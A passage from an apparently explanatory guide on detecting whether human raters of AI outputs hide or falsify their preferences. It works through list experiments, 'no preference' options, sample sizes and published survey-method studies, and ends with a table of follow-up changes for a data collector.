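Raters can also choose "no preference" to hide a view they are afraid to state or to save effort. Honest uses should be most common on bland items such as greetings, where Ghafouri and colleagues classed every contradictory rating in PRISM as a non-attitude. If 25% of the ordinary group choose it on political items but only 15% of the protected group do, and the two groups use it equally often on recipes, about 10% of the ordinary group were probably using it to hide a view.

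Choosing "prefer not to say" can itself look revealing, so a fearful rater may give the safe answer instead. The collector should therefore treat this option like the objection button, with normal pay and no effect on quality scores. Some refusals will still be ambiguous, as they were in the English school survey.

### Asking with a list

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without asking any of them to reveal it. Suppose raters see two political answers, and the collector wants to know how many prefer the one that criticised the government. After the batch, the collector shows 500 raters four harmless statements, such as "The shorter recipe was better", and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another 500 see the same four statements plus "The answer that criticised the government was better". A third group of 500 rates the two political answers directly.

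If the average count is 2.00 for the short list and 2.35 for the long list, the extra statement added 0.35 per person, which implies that 35% of raters preferred the critical answer. If only 22% say so when asked directly, more than a third of those who preferred it are hiding their preference.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the list estimate is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 6.3 points. The true share could easily be anywhere from 23% to 47%, and the 13-point gap is only about two standard errors. A pilot of this size would detect a true 13-point gap about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,000 people in each of the three groups.

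The same method can measure falsification itself, if the extra statement is "I gave at least one rating that wasn't my real opinion". Either way, the result applies only to the group, so the collector can't use it to identify which ratings to correct.

A rater who agrees with everything on the long list, or with nothing, has revealed their view. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists, warns that people may change their count to avoid this. The harmless statements should therefore include one that most people agree with and one that few do. It also helps if people who agree with one of these statements tend to disagree with another, since counts then vary less.

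### When a list is worth the extra noise

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases and found that the results typically differed by less than ten points. The table shows averages for several subjects.

| Subject | Estimates | Direct answers compared with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | 21 | 14 points higher |
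| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | 13 | 8 points lower |
| Vote buying | 19 | 8 points lower |
| Having voted | 10 | 7 points higher, but possibly zero |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | 4 points higher, but possibly zero |

The result for racial prejudice surprised the researchers, who had expected people to hide it. The differences were largest where people might fear punishment by a government. Suspension is a milder punishment, but it also comes from someone with power over the rater, so the results for authoritarian regimes may be a better guide to raters' behavior than those for prejudice. These differences between the two methods measure dishonesty only if people answer the lists correctly.

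Blair and colleagues suggest four questions for deciding whether to expect a problem:

1. Does the respondent have someone in mind who might care about the answer?
2. Do they believe that this person or organisation could work out what they said?
3. Do they think it prefers a particular answer?
4. Do they expect to suffer if they don't give that answer?

If the answer to any of these four questions is no, the bias may be small. The answer to the third is usually no when raters compare two recipes, but all four answers could easily be yes when they rate the collector's own conduct.

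Even where bias is likely, a list can be less accurate than a direct question because its estimates vary more. Blair and colleagues calculate that their variance is typically about 14 times as high, so matching the precision of 2,000 direct answers would take 28,000 people. With 1,000 people, a list gives the more accurate estimate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.5 points, and with 2,000, only if it is off by more than four. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were too small to justify using a list.

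Lists are even worse for comparing groups. With 2,000 people, a list has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if their views differ by more than 20 points. A collector should therefore compare the two halves of the pilot using ordinary ratings, then use the list after choosing a procedure to estimate how much falsification remains. Blair and colleagues also recommend considering cheaper changes that separate people from their answers, since these can reduce bias without adding noise.

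Showing everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on only one, roughly halves the variance but may not make the answers better. Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler (2019), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, analysed 303 comparisons and found that the double version seemed to perform worse than the single one. Overall, they found that lists moved estimates by an average of 8.5 points in the direction researchers took to be more honest, but they expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from 11 points in the wrong direction to 28 points in the right one.

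### Why more unpopular answers may not mean more honesty

Most of these studies, like those of randomised response, assume that more admissions indicate greater accuracy. Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, show how this assumption can fail. They asked people in New Zealand and London whether they had voted in their country's 2017 general election, then checked official records of who had.

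In New Zealand, the estimated share of nonvoters from the direct question was 15.8 points below the official figure for the population, while the estimate from the list was 10.2 points below. The London results were similar. A researcher without individual records would have concluded that the list had made nonvoters more honest.

The records showed that 29% of nonvoters in New Zealand and 27% in London claimed to have voted when asked directly. But the lists didn't reduce those false claims, and may have increased them. Instead, they wrongly counted more actual voters as nonvoters, by about seven points in New Zealand and six in London, though the London increase could be chance. Overall, the lists were seven to eight points less accurate than the direct questions.

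Careless answers are a likely reason. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, and the difference of 0.5 makes it look as though half of them hold the sensitive view. Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that between 7% and 14% of their respondents answered the lists carelessly or made mistakes. In the example about the government, if the true share were 22% but 14% of people picked a number at random, the list would give about 26%, which would explain four of the 13 points.

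A list is more useful when the hidden view is common. Assuming 7% of people answer carelessly, Kuhn and Vivyan calculate that when 9% hold the view, a list classifies people more accurately than a direct question only if more than 39% of those who hold it would deny it. When 30% hold the view, the threshold falls to 12%.

A collector can check for careless answers by giving another group a long list whose extra statement is true of nobody, such as "I completed this batch on a submarine". If the average count still rises, some people are responding to the length of the list. The collector can also ask people to recall the first and last statements. In London, about 12% of people both failed to recall at least one of them and answered unusually fast, and the list was much less accurate for them.

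The pilot has the same weakness. Suppose 20% of the ordinary group choose the unpopular answer, B. If anonymity makes a fifth of the protected group click at random, B's share rises to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26% without anyone becoming more honest. Random clicking would also lower accuracy on the uncontested items from, say, 98% to 88%. If B becomes more common and accuracy on those items stays at 98%, greater honesty is a much better explanation than random clicking, though the protection may also have attracted raters with different views.

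### Tests with a known answer

As with randomised response, the strictest tests rely on knowing the truth about each person, because false denials and false admissions can cancel out in a group total.

Records can show what raters did, if not what they thought. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,500 workers on Prolific whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study there. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes. A double list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, but the difference could easily be chance. The list estimate had a wider margin of error even though four times as many people answered the list questions.

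The researchers then matched the Prolific records of 408 other workers with their donated ChatGPT histories, and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help at least once. All 408 used ChatGPT weekly, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the survey's. But about 63% of the survey sample were also weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, and nobody else used AI, the true rate in the survey sample would have been about 43%.

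Much of that gap may have causes other than fear. AI help appeared in only 1% of the 408 workers' submissions, so many people could have forgotten using it or thought that a single question didn't count. A list may help unwilling people admit something, but only if they remember it.

For opinions, the collector can compare ratings with raters' later choices. Suppose raters compare two assistants and can then use one of them privately for an hour. If 40% choose the blunter assistant but only 25% rated it higher, some of the ratings may have been false. The gap doesn't prove that raters lied, because they might want one thing for themselves and another for the public. An independent intermediary should record the choices, because raters who expect the collector to see them may make the safe choice again.

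A researcher could also plant the opinions. In such a test, 800 volunteers each draw a card that tells them which output to treat as their favourite, and half of them get B. They know that reporting B carries a small risk of losing a bonus. The researcher knows what was on every card and can count both kinds of error. The results might look like this:

| | Ordinary procedure | Added protection |
|---|---|---|
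| Drew B and reported B | 280 of 400 | 340 of 400 |
| Drew A and reported A | 392 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| All reports of B | 36% | 47.5% |
| Wrong reports | 128 | 100 |

In this example, protection produces 92 more reports of B, of which 60 are honest and 32 are mistakes by people who drew A. Protection is still worth having because total errors fall from 128 to 100, but the rise in reports of B overstates the benefit. The test is also limited because fear of losing a small bonus may not resemble fear of losing a job.

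### What to change next

The table applies only if the differences are too large to be due to chance. Several causes can operate at once, so the collector should test each change in another small pilot before adopting it.

| Pattern in the pilot | Likely cause | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| With protection, more people take part and the safe answer loses ground on contested items | Fearful raters were staying silent | Keep the protection and report bounds for the older ratings |
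| Participation is the same, but the safe answer loses ground on contested items only | Raters were giving false answers | Keep the protection and collect the older contested ratings again |
| With protection, contested answers move towards an even split and more uncontested answers are wrong | Anonymity has made raters careless | Keep the anonymity and add golden questions with a small bonus |
| Fewer people take part with protection | The notice worries people, or the procedure is too much trouble | Shorten the notice and simplify the steps |
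| With protection, fewer people choose "no preference" or "prefer not to say" on contested items | Raters were using these options to hide their views | Keep the protection and treat the older responses as missing |
| "No preference" is common on bland items in both groups | The outputs really are about equally good | Replace those pairs |
| Both groups skip many items on every subject | Too little time or unclear instructions | Allow more time and rewrite the instructions |
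| The groups give the same answers, but a list finds more people with the unpopular view | Raters don't trust the protection, or they are answering the list carelessly | Test a statement that is true of nobody, then try an independent intermediary |
| The groups give the same answers, and a large list experiment finds no gap | Fear has little effect on these items, or raters don't trust either method | Have an outsider interview some raters before paying for more protection |
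| Raters say they trust the protection, but later choices still contradict their ratings | Some raters may be trying to steer the model, or want something different for themselves | Ask about the model's purpose and offer a paid way to object |
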